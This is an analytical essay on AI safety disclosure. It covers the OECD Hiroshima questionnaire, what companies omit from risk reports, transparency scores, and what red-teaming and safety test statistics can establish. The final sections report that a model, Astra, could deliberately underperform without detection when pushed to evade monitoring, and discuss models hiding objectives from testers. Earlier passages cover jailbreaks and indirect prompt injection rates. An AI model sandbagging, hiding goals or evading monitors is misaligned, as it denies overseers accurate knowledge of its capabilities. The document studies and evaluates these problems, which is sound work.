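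The 2025 answers give reasons to agree with companies that version 1 should not be used to rank them, even though they have an obvious interest in not being ranked. A score for detail would penalize Anthropic for keeping its results on another page and a consultancy for having no models. A score for claimed practices would reward companies for presenting plans as existing practices, which would give Preferred Networks a reason to leave out its most useful sentence.

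### What a count of ticks measures

The tick-boxes in version 2.0 produce counts. For example, 20 of the 26 organisations with AI agents report specific practices for identifying the risks. In the same analysis, from 1 December 2026, the OECD found that 16 of the 26 describe how they deal with agents when managing risks over a system's lifetime. Eight describe assessing the whole system, which includes the model and the tools, data, memory and other software that an agent can reach. One of the eight is a firm with fewer than ten employees.

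These numbers fall as the practice becomes more specific and takes more writing to report. Some organisations may tick a box without having much to describe, so the count of 20 could be too high. But a busy company with good practices may also write a short answer and leave things out, so the count of eight could be too low.

The total of 20 is consistent with very different numbers of organisations having a serious practice. Suppose, hypothetically, that every organisation with a serious practice reports one. If none of the others do, 20 of the 26 have a serious practice. If half of the others also claim one, the number is 14, since half of the remaining 12 is six. If 70% of the others claim one, the number is six. Organisations must specify what they do in the box on agent risks, which probably discourages some empty claims, but the OECD doesn't check what they write.

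The blank boxes may be more informative than the ticked ones. Six of the 26 organisations build or deploy agents but report no specific practice for identifying the agents' risks. Because ticking a box is easy and makes an organisation look better, these six probably don't have such a practice, or at least haven't thought about it much.

Each organisation also counts once, whatever its size. The OECD notes that some of the 26 run a handful of agents for internal research, while others have put agent features into thousands of product releases. The figure of 20 out of 26, or 77%, is therefore a share of organisations that volunteered to report, not of the agents in use or the people who depend on them, and it can't be extended to companies that chose not to report. Trends will also be difficult to interpret, because about half of the 31 organisations in the 2026 sample were new. Even if the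 OECD had asked the same questions in 2025, a change in the totals could mean only that different organisations had answered.

Readers can compare ticked boxes only if every company means the same thing by ticking them. In a footnote to version 2.0, the OECD defines internal red-teaming as imitating an adversary's attack on "an enterprise's security posture". This is the older meaning, from computer security, where the target is a company's network rather than a model's behaviour. OpenAI described both kinds of red-teaming in 2025. The GPT-4o testers attacked the model, and a security firm, SpecterOps, simulated attacks on the company's own computer systems. A company that had red-teamed only its computer systems could truthfully tick the box, but readers interested in how its models behave would probably misunderstand the answer.

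The OECD argues that version 2.0 makes reported practices easier to compare. It does let a reader quickly see which organisations claim a given practice. But two organisations that tick the same box may not do similar things, and the reader can only check this from their descriptions, which can vary as much as the old answers did.

### Flexible questions or uniform ones?

The main argument for flexible questions is that the organisations have little in common. A form that suited OpenAI would make little sense for a preparatory school. Bogen and colleagues note that a single rigid format could be irrelevant to some organisations, impossible for others to complete, or misleading. For example, companies that sell software to other businesses often don't control the data that goes into that software, and a small firm that builds on another company's model may know little about how the supplier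 trained the model. If such firms had to give a figure for everything, some of the figures would be meaningless.

Flexibility may also help the companies. According to the review, organisations can use the questionnaire to clarify who is responsible for what, find gaps, gather scattered policies in one place and agree on vocabulary. For a company that already has good procedures, having to complete the form by a deadline can get departments to talk to each other. These benefits are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly what participants say, and participants are likely to think well of a project they have spent time on. Bogen and colleagues asked in their survey whether filling in the form had helped bring about changes to the organisation's policies, but the review does not give the number who said yes.

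None of these internal benefits depends on companies' answers being comparable. A company could find gaps in its own procedures by filling in a questionnaire that nobody else saw. So the benefits are a good reason to continue the scheme, but they don't show that it meets its stated aim.

Companies also hope to benefit from how outsiders respond to their reports. Salesforce, an American business software company that has reported in both years, makes the case for these benefits in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, a post on the OECD's site. But transparency can give a company an advantage over competitors only if customers can tell its report from a weaker one. Bogen and colleagues make a similar point about reputation: a company with strong practices has less reason to report if outsiders can't see that they are strong. They add that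 companies with gaps may resist a more uniform form because it would make those gaps easier to see. This limits how uniform a voluntary scheme can make its form, since those companies can stop reporting.

Flexible questions can also be hard to answer. Companies told the OECD that they weren't sure whether to write about the whole organisation or a particular system, or whether to answer as a developer or a deployer. Some people Bogen and colleagues consulted thought the time needed to settle such questions could discourage companies. Small firms have the fewest staff to spare for this work.

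Much of this dispute depends on who the reports are for. If they are mainly for the companies that write them and others who want to borrow ideas, an essay in the company's own terms is fine. A customer choosing between two suppliers, or an official checking on a whole industry, needs the same facts from each company. The OECD's stated aim is comparability, so it is fair to judge the scheme by whether it serves these readers. On testing before release, version 1 plainly did not. The four answers to 1c differ in scope, in role and in what they count, and a reader cannot adjust for those differences to compare the testing itself.

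A partial solution is to standardise questions within each role but let them differ between roles. Bogen and colleagues recommend separate guidance for model developers, deployers and advisers, a mix of fixed and open questions, and a stable core to which the OECD could add modules as technology changes. Version 2.0 partly does this by marking its questions by role. However, the OECD's website lets visitors browse the reports by keyword, country and reporting period, but not by role or size, although the form collects both. Bogen and colleagues had asked for filters by type of organisation, size and topic.

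### The reviewers' proposals for better questions

To get past vague answers, Bogen and colleagues propose that the OECD publish short examples of good reporting on each topic and either set minimum expectations or add sub-questions. For the part of the form on identifying and evaluating risk, they suggest asking whether a report:

- explains how the company decides which risks to deal with first
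- indicates which types of harm its procedures cover, including everyday harms as well as extreme ones
- discusses how independent the safety teams are from product teams and commercial pressure
- discusses who makes decisions in high-risk situations, and how staff can escalate a problem
- explains at which stages the company identifies risks, documents them and approves the next step, and who is responsible at each stage
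- discusses oversight by the board
- documents measures that go beyond what the law requires

These sub-questions would have made a difference to the 2025 answers. In its section on risk identification, OpenAI answers two of the seven fairly well by listing the harms it considers and explaining that it rates risks by likelihood and impact. It doesn't say there who can stop a release or how independent its safety teams are. Anthropic answers none of the seven in its own text. It would have had to write new answers or, as Bogen and colleagues suggest, copy the relevant passages from its website into the form. Bogen and colleagues also want companies to briefly explain each link they use.

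Version 2.0 addresses some of this, for instance by asking who has the authority to deploy a model and how problems reach more senior staff. But all seven sub-questions are about procedures. A company could answer every one in detail, and document its process much better, without reporting a single test result or adding any verified information. Bogen and colleagues separately recommend adding quantitative measures, but they don't say which ones. They also warn that demanding too much detail could drive away smaller companies. This concern applies less to the few developers of the largest models, which already publish long model reports and could copy the main figures into the form.

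The OECD encourages organisations to update their reports once a year. Bogen and colleagues suggest tying updates to major changes instead, such as a serious incident or a large jump in what a model can do, and this might be the easiest of their proposals to adopt. GPT-6 Astra reaching OpenAI's Critical threshold would surely have qualified. OpenAI would then have had to file new answers, and readers of its latest report would know that those answers took the finding into account.

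## Which risks and tests do companies leave out?

A company can leave almost any risk or test result out of its answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire, or not answer it at all. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out conditions under which readers would be right to assume that omitted information is unfavorable.

### How silence can reveal bad news

Suppose five companies sell similar models, and each has privately measured how often its model gives dangerous help when it should refuse. The failure rates are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Customers know these five figures but not which company has which. If no company publishes its rate, customers assume each one's is the average, 3%.

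The company at 1% does better by publishing, which starts a process economists call unravelling. Customers then know that the four silent companies average 3.5%, so the company at 2% looks worse than it is and publishes too. The average for the silent three rises to 4%, and the company at 3% publishes for the same reason, leaving two with an average of 4.5%. Once the company at 4% publishes, customers can work out the last company's rate even though it has published nothing.

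No law forces anyone to publish in this example, but the result depends on several conditions. Customers must be able to check a published figure, or the company with a 5% failure rate would claim 1%. Publishing must put little burden on a company. Customers must notice which companies are silent and think worse of them. They must also know that a silent company has measured its failure rate, because a company that never ran the test has no result to hide.

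Fairly small departures from these conditions stop the process early. Suppose the cost of publishing hurts a company as much as looking 0.75 percentage points worse would. The company at 4% would look only half a point better by publishing, so it stays silent along with the company at 5%, and customers can't tell the two apart. If the cost is equivalent to 1.25 points, the company at 3% stays silent too. Or suppose publishing is free, but some customers don't notice when a company is silent and still assume 3%. Once more than a third of customers do this, the company at 4% looks better on average if it stays silent.

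For AI, the condition that readers notice what a company leaves out probably fails most clearly. To notice a missing test, a reader has to know which tests a careful company would have run, and there is no agreed list. Outsiders can also rarely confirm a claim about red-teaming or repeat a test.

Publishing an existing result takes little work, but it can harm the company. A published weakness may help attackers or give a competitor something to mention to customers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, a study of what large companies say publicly about AI risks, argue that companies gain little credit for disclosing these risks and may attract criticism, because disclosure is not yet normal. If so, careful companies also have reasons to keep quiet, and silence is only weak evidence of bad results.

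Researchers can make silence easier to notice by drawing up a list of risks or tests and counting the gaps.

### What companies tell investors

American public companies file a yearly report, the 10-K, in which they must describe the most significant risks to their business or securities. Omitting one can lead to lawsuits, fines or criminal charges, so companies have more to lose by leaving out a risk here than in a voluntary questionnaire. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these filings, covering 2020 to 2024, for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% to 43%.

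Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 444 sentences from the 2024 filings of 50 companies, including the ten largest listed American technology firms, and found that the companies mostly wrote about harm to their own business. Legal risks, such as new regulation and copyright claims, came up most often, followed by competitive risks, such as falling behind rivals. Companies also mentioned some risks to society, especially cyberattacks and fraud by other people. None of the 50 mentioned the environmental harms of AI, job losses, dangerous capabilities or the risks of several AI systems interacting.

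The form covers risks to the company, so these omissions are less damning than they look. A software firm can honestly conclude that job losses elsewhere won't hurt its shareholders. It is more troubling that, when the large technology firms did mention risks, they tended to attribute harm to third parties, such as customers who misuse a model, and rarely to their own choices as developers.

Much of the wording would also suit any company. Meta warned investors that there was "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products or services", which is true of almost any technology. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, and some of them may have just added a standard paragraph. Readers learn little from a vague warning when a company has nothing to lose by including it and takes a legal risk by leaving it out.

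### Risks that large companies don't acknowledge

Saeri and colleagues searched more widely, covering AI policies, ethics principles and sustainability reports as well as annual reports. They studied the 100 largest listed companies in the world by market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They found 539 documents, mostly collected in January and February 2026. A language model marked the passages in which a company recognised that an AI risk existed or was relevant, and sorted them into 24 types of risk. People then reviewed the result for every company and every risk. The researchers also emailed 178 of the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, but only 16 replied.

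Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk at all. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62%, give or take eight points. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements, and they are the first five in this table:

| Risk | Acknowledged by the largest 100 | By the largest 1,000 (estimate) | Among the five that experts judged most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% | No |
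| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% | Yes |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% | No |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% | No |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 10.6% | No |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% | Yes |
| Misalignment (AI acting against its designers' or users' goals) | 2% | 0.2% | No |
| Competitive dynamics (racing at the expense of safety) | 0% | 0.9% | Yes |
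| Power centralization (in the hands of those who control AI) | 0% | 0% | Yes |

The last column comes from a companion study in which 272 AI risk experts rated the same risks over three rounds. Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that the experts considered most severe. The rank correlation between acknowledgement and severity was −0.16, where zero means no relationship. Because there were so few risks to compare, the uncertainty range runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so a weak positive or fairly strong negative relationship is still possible.

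The experts may also be too pessimistic. They gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030 if governments and companies add no new safeguards. People who choose to study AI risk are probably more worried about it than most. The sample also includes Nestlé, and it would be odd for a food company to write at length about misalignment.

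The experts also rated how vulnerable each sector is to each risk, on a five-point scale. Among the 100 largest companies, the chance of acknowledging a risk rose by 7.4 percentage points with each extra point of vulnerability. Even so, companies in sectors rated "extremely vulnerable" to a risk did not acknowledge it 77% of the time.

Thirteen of the top 100 companies develop general-purpose models, including Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Alibaba. They acknowledged about eight risks each, more than any other group. Eleven of them acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment. This may be because discrimination is a familiar legal problem, for which large companies already have policies and lawyers, while misalignment is less familiar, and a developer that acknowledges it is admitting that its own product might not do what the developer intends.

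The 15% is probably too low as a measure of what developers have made public, because Saeri and colleagues left out model reports. They reasonably argued that these reports deal with single systems and not with how a company is run. But a model report is where a developer is most likely to discuss misalignment and dangerous capabilities. Google could publish test results for both in a model report, and the study could still count it as having disclosed nothing about either. The study also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, because it includes only companies listed on a stock exchange.

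A company can also acknowledge a risk such as misalignment without doing anything about it, or work hard on the problem without reporting it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks but only 68 acknowledged any of the 24 risks, so at least three described measures without naming any of those risks.

### Linking risks to remedies

Saeri and colleagues had planned to match each measure with the risk it addressed, but companies rarely gave enough detail. They propose that reporting forms ask companies directly which risks they face and which measures address each one. For example, a bank might write that it faces AI-assisted fraud and that its staff phone customers before releasing large transfers. A reader could then judge whether phoning is enough, now that AI can imitate voices.

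Saeri and colleagues point out that version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire doesn't ask for this link. They propose that every large company report on a short common list of risks, plus risks specific to its sector and its role in developing or using AI. They cite the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a partial precedent because it requires an organisation to list every control and justify including or excluding it.

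A fixed list of risks would make omissions much easier to notice, because readers would see a blank next to a risk without having to know in advance what to look for. It wouldn't make the answers easier to check. A company could enter a mitigation it hasn't put into practice, or fill every row with the kind of phrases companies use in their 10-Ks. Regulators and journalists would still have specific entries to ask about.

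### Models without published test results

A company can acknowledge a risk without testing for it. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reports that the firm found results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine models, or 1.1%, had results available at or before launch. Timing matters because developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

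SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it was about a specific model and gave a figure or a substantive finding on a matter such as harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. It didn't count general statements that a company had evaluated a model, since those would show only a documented process.

SemiAnalysis's counting method probably makes the 3.6% look worse than it is. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the total includes 116 research models, and the firm didn't apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A developer that released a model in eight sizes and published thorough tests of the largest would get credit for one release in eight. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, because the companies name versions and sizes differently.

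SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests spanning cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. That finding doesn't depend on how one counts sizes. It gave no comparable figures for American developers, so its count can't show how far apart the two countries are. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published model reports for major launches.

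In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie think tank explains that Chinese AI developers do have to run a battery of tests and submit them to regulators. This takes many hours of staff time, but the overwhelming majority of that time goes on political and social content. So even if the government published everything it received, readers might learn little about whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

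When a company's report doesn't mention safety tests, outsiders can't tell from it whether the company ran any. DeepSeek is an example. According to Arab 48, the company states in a general document about its models that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests. But its report on one model, v3.2, mentions no safety tests before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* concluded that the company did not appear to have run any, but allowed that it might have run them without publishing the results. A LessWrong post, *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, relays an anonymous claim that DeepSeek does test for dangerous capabilities but doesn't mention it. That claim is weak evidence because it is anonymous and second-hand, but the v3.2 report can't refute it, since it doesn't cover the subject.

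A missing result should worry an outsider more when developers that run tests usually publish the results. Suppose half of all developers test for dangerous capabilities. If only one in five of those publishes, a developer that has published nothing has a 44% chance of having tested. If four in five publish, the chance falls to 17%. An American developer that launched a major model without a report would therefore deserve more suspicion than a Chinese developer that did the same, at least while publication is more common in the United States.

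### Scores for openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and release; and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

The researchers asked companies to report on each indicator, and seven did. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond to their draft scores, and their responses raised the average by nearly ten points. A company can therefore raise its score considerably by spending time on the index.

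| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that the companies wrote for the index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven company reports, six compiled by the researchers |

The fall from 58 to 41 doesn't by itself show that companies became more secretive. Only nine of the 100 indicators are the same as in 2024, 55 are new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for. The number of companies that wrote their own reports also halved.

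Some of the fall is probably real, though, because companies that took part in both years lost very different numbers of points. Amazon lost two, Google six, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Stricter questions alone should have lowered their scores by roughly similar amounts. The new questions may have suited some companies better than others, but that probably doesn't explain all of a 27-point difference. Some companies also clearly stopped disclosing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

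Companies disclose least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They disclose somewhat more about risks and tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' risks but often leave out the methods and other details outsiders would need to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, although a model that has already seen the questions can score well without being any more capable.

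The scores also fit poorly with the idea that companies will keep disclosing more to avoid looking worse than their rivals. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but have little to gain from a high one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may be more likely than consumers to ask about information a company leaves out. But all three wrote their own reports for the index, which may explain some of their lead.

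Seven developers, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined to take part and received no score. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. xAI didn't submit a report either, but the researchers still gave it a score of 14, the joint lowest mark.

Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer a survey from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety think tank, and all four finished fifth or lower among the nine companies in its 2026 safety ranking, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. One of the ranking's six categories was information sharing, so not answering could have lowered their scores even if their safety work was good. Mistral, which came last, said the ranking's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models.

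A company's refusal to answer one set of questions also doesn't reliably predict how it will respond to other sets. Microsoft declined to take part in the transparency index but wrote the longest of the Hiroshima submissions in 2025.

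## What can a published test result establish?

A published test result is usually a score, such as the share of questions a model answered or of attacks it refused. The score describes one version of a model under one set of conditions. Readers mostly want to know something broader, such as whether the product on sale is dangerous. To get from one to the other, they need at least seven details:

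- which version of the model the testers used
- which safeguards were on
- how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability (evaluators call this elicitation)
- how many trials they ran
- what they compared the score with, such as experts or people working without the model
- what score would have counted as dangerous, and whether the company fixed it beforehand
- who ran the test, and who could change the write-up

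The STREAM standard covers the first six in much more depth. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set it out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 questions, some of them alternatives, about how a model report presents tests of chemical and biological knowledge. A few cover details that are easy to overlook: whether human graders agreed with each other, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed with the interpretation. STREAM has no question about who ran the test, and it covers only the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test.

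Leaving out one detail can change what a score means. If testers leave the safeguards on, refusals can hide an ability that a jailbreak would expose. The name of a test can also mislead readers. OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, a published set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, but made the questions open-ended. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but a reader who compared o3's score with an older multiple-choice score would be comparing results from two different tests.

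McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company leave out details that could help an attacker, show them to an independent body such as a national AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

### The checklist applied to a biology exercise

Anthropic's November 2026 model report for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes an exercise in which teams used the model on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and graders marked the teams' reports. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, the company's threshold for a model that could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. Zvi Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi, quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for sets of questions, but much of it also applies to exercises with people.

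| Detail | The Mythos 5.2 exercise |
|---|---|
| Version | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Safeguards | Looser in biology than those of Fable 5.2, the public version |
| Elicitation | Teams, including one of phage experts, with about 16 hours; they reported significant problems with the product and its tools |
| Trials | 16 participants in each scenario |
| Comparison | Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the reports without the model: 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5 |
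| Result | No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |
| Threshold | Mowshowitz asks for clarity on what number would have crossed it |
| Who ran it | Anthropic reports it; the company ran most tests of the previous version in-house |

The rise from 8.4 to 15 days is weak evidence of a large increase in how much the model helps. The figure is an estimate, and it reflects both the quality of the work and the time saved, because a more ambitious report takes longer to reproduce. Most participants (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) thought they couldn't have finished in time without the model, but this is also a judgement. Giving similar teams the same task without the model would have measured the difference. Since people worked in teams, there were also fewer independent results than participants.

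The feasibility scores are more direct evidence about the threshold. They suggest the model did not get any team close to a workable plan, though the product problems may have held the teams back. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision, but a reader can't tell how close the decision was without knowing whether Anthropic would have acted on a score of 4 or only on an 8.

### Two companies, two scores

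OpenAI and Anthropic published model reports two days apart in September 2026, and both tested how their models respond to harmful requests. OpenAI built its main test from conversations that resemble difficult examples from customer use, choosing cases its existing models did not yet handle well. It ran the test without the product's safeguards and warns that the error rates don't represent normal traffic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, covers single requests and longer conversations. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 by itself and then on the claude.ai website, where added safety instructions improved the results.

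Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each reported a rate of safe answers, and one rate was 90% and the other 97%. The gap could come from the models, but it could also come from OpenAI's choice of questions that its models tend to get wrong, from Anthropic's website instructions, or from different definitions of a safe answer.

Using the same test removes only some of these problems. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, lists scores of 42.4% for Astra and 30.4% for Fable 5.1 on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. According to the post, OpenAI measured its highest cyber scores with production safeguards off. Anthropic's summary of its cyber tests mostly discusses Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, so the "Fable 5.1" label in noze's table may be wrong. If the label is right, the 30.4% partly measures how often Fable's safeguards intervened.

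The number of attempts allowed can affect a score as much as the choice of model. On another test in the same post, which requires working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first try and 99.2% within four tries. Its predecessor's score rose from 55.9% to 68.7% with the same extra tries. These gains of 11 and 13 points are about as large as the 12-point gap on ExploitGym.

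Red-teaming results are even harder to compare because the attackers also differ. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates can measure safety. It notes that Anthropic has called red-teaming a "qualitative approach" that can lead to quantitative tests.

### How much risk a clean test leaves

Suppose testers run n trials and see no failures. If the trials are independent and the model fails each one with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 trials.

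A test with no failures in 300 trials doesn't rule out a failure rate of 1%, because a model that fails on one in every hundred requests would still get through 300 trials without a failure about 5% of the time. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the test leaves open a 1% rate, which matters for a product that may have millions of uses.

| Trials, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
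|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | about 5,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

How bad these numbers are depends on the kind of failure. Ten thousand rude replies in a million would be embarrassing, but the same number of useful answers about making a pathogen could be catastrophic.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, and often they aren't. Test writers tend to produce many variations on a few templates, so a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. If a test set has families of 25 similar prompts with a correlation of 0.1 between results in a family, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 3.4. The 300 trials then count as about 88 independent trials, and the bound rises to roughly 3.4%. Grading errors can also raise the bound, which doubles if the grader notices only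 half of the failures.

A mismatch between the test set and real use is more serious, because no correction based on the test results can fix it. Suppose the model passes all 300 test prompts, which are in English, but fails on every request in another language. If those make up 5% of real requests, a million uses would bring 50,000 failures, five times the supposed upper limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the general point that without an assumption linking the test set to real use, a clean result puts no limit on failures in use.

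Kaur also compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity in wording and meaning, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This difference may not be a flaw, since the test prompts imitate attacks and most users aren't attacking anything. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody outside the companies can easily check whether the test prompts resemble them.

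Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its jailbreak tests of Astra, where the model passes only if it resists every attempt within the attacker's budget.

Most scores are still averages. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of its automated indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads while working for someone else. This is a big improvement on the previous figure of 96.23%, but about 2,100 out of a million attacks of the same strength would still succeed.

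### When a clean result should change a reader's mind

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, calculates how far a clean result should shift a reader's beliefs by comparing two hypotheses, usually that the failure rate is p and that it is half of p. A clean result is more likely under the lower rate, and the ratio of the two likelihoods is the factor by which the reader's odds in favour of the lower rate should increase.

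AdvBench has 520 prompts. A run with no failures is about 14 times as likely if the model's failure rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate over the higher one. The ratio is only 1.3 for rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, and for 0.005% and 0.01% it is 1.03, which is hardly evidence at all. A test of this size can therefore provide useful evidence about common failures, but not much about the rare, catastrophic ones that companies' safety frameworks mostly concern.

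A larger test gives stronger evidence, but rarer failures require many more prompts. To raise the odds in favour of safety tenfold, testers need 458 prompts without a failure at a 1% failure rate, and about 46,000 at 0.01%. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most anyone could feasibly run. At that limit, if the higher of the two rates is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a test with no failures cannot double the odds in favour of safety.

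This arithmetic is correct, but the ceiling on test size is an assumption. OpenAI ran more than 54,000 tasks in one simulation of Astra, and automated attackers might well produce millions of prompts. Ten million would lower Kaur's boundary a hundredfold. It would probably be harder to make those prompts independent and similar to real misuse, and to grade them almost without error. Kaur also doesn't claim that any particular kind of weapons risk lies below the boundary, because its true rate is unknown.

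According to Kaur, when failures are fairly common, finding no failures is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure, by a factor of 1.4 at a rate of 1%. This claim is easy to misread, because at that rate both results favour the safer hypothesis, so there is no opposing evidence to cancel out. In 520 trials, a model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times, and one with a 0.5% rate two or three times. A single failure therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of about seven, and no failures favours it even more. With 520 prompts, finding no failures outweighs a failure that favours the higher rate only when that rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Kaur does mention that a single failure can favour either hypothesis, but not in the abstract.

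Kaur is more useful on human red-teaming. A red-teamer who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each to the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. One skilled campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts if it would usually succeed against an unsafe model and usually fail against a safe one.

Four private firms found no serious jailbreak in Astra. Treating their attempts as four independent trials gives an upper bound of 53% on the success rate, so similar campaigns could succeed about half the time. If such firms would break a weakly defended model 90% of the time and a well-defended one 10% of the time, four failures should multiply the odds that Astra is well defended by more than 6,000. If they would still break the weakly defended model 90% of the time but the well-defended one 85% of the time, the odds should rise only about fivefold.

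Testers can estimate the first of these rates by running the same procedure on a model known to have the weakness. Kaur writes that AI developers routinely build such models, but that almost none publish the rate. The second rate is harder to estimate, because measuring how often testers break a safe model requires knowing that the model is safe.

Companies often leave out simpler numbers too. In a preliminary look at nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate published with the exact number of failures and the exact total. Even exact numbers can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported for Claude 2 that four of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, and readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is the rate users would care about because they receive individual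 responses.

### Claims about hidden properties

Some safety claims can't be settled by counting failures, however many trials are run. One is the claim that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues but conceals from the people testing it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws and official guidance increasingly require evidence that models have no such objectives, while current tests examine only behaviour. They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access that a legal text presumes and the access that outside evaluators have.

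Their central argument is that a test record can't be used to distinguish a model with no hidden objective from one that has a hidden objective but behaves well in every test, because both produce the same record.

That is right if the second model hides its objective perfectly. If it reveals the objective in one test out of 50, it would pass 150 independent tests only about 5% of the time, so a clean record would be good evidence against a hidden objective. But nobody knows how often such a model would reveal its objective, and the rate may fall as models improve. Behavioural tests can therefore provide evidence against hidden objectives, but using that evidence to estimate an upper limit on the risk requires an assumption about how well the model hides. Seth and Sankarapu would revise their view if, over two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without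 looking inside the models.

The argument applies to more claims than the paper's table suggests. The table lists the presence of a capability as something that behavioural tests can establish. But when a company reports that a model is below a capability threshold, it is claiming that a capability is absent, and a model could hide a capability as well as a goal. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

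The claim about what governments demand is weaker. Seth and Sankarapu classified 21 legal and policy texts by the access that each "implicitly assumes", which is a matter of judgement. They checked only four of the texts against the original wording. California's 2025 law, SB 53, has penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but they write that it dropped the civil penalties in an earlier bill. One of their main examples is a European rule that the people overseeing an AI system must be able to "correctly interpret" its output, which has little to do with hidden objectives.

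They acknowledge that a company can often satisfy a law with documents or its own assessment. If so, the law doesn't require the impossible. But readers would be wrong to treat compliance as proof that a model has no hidden goals.

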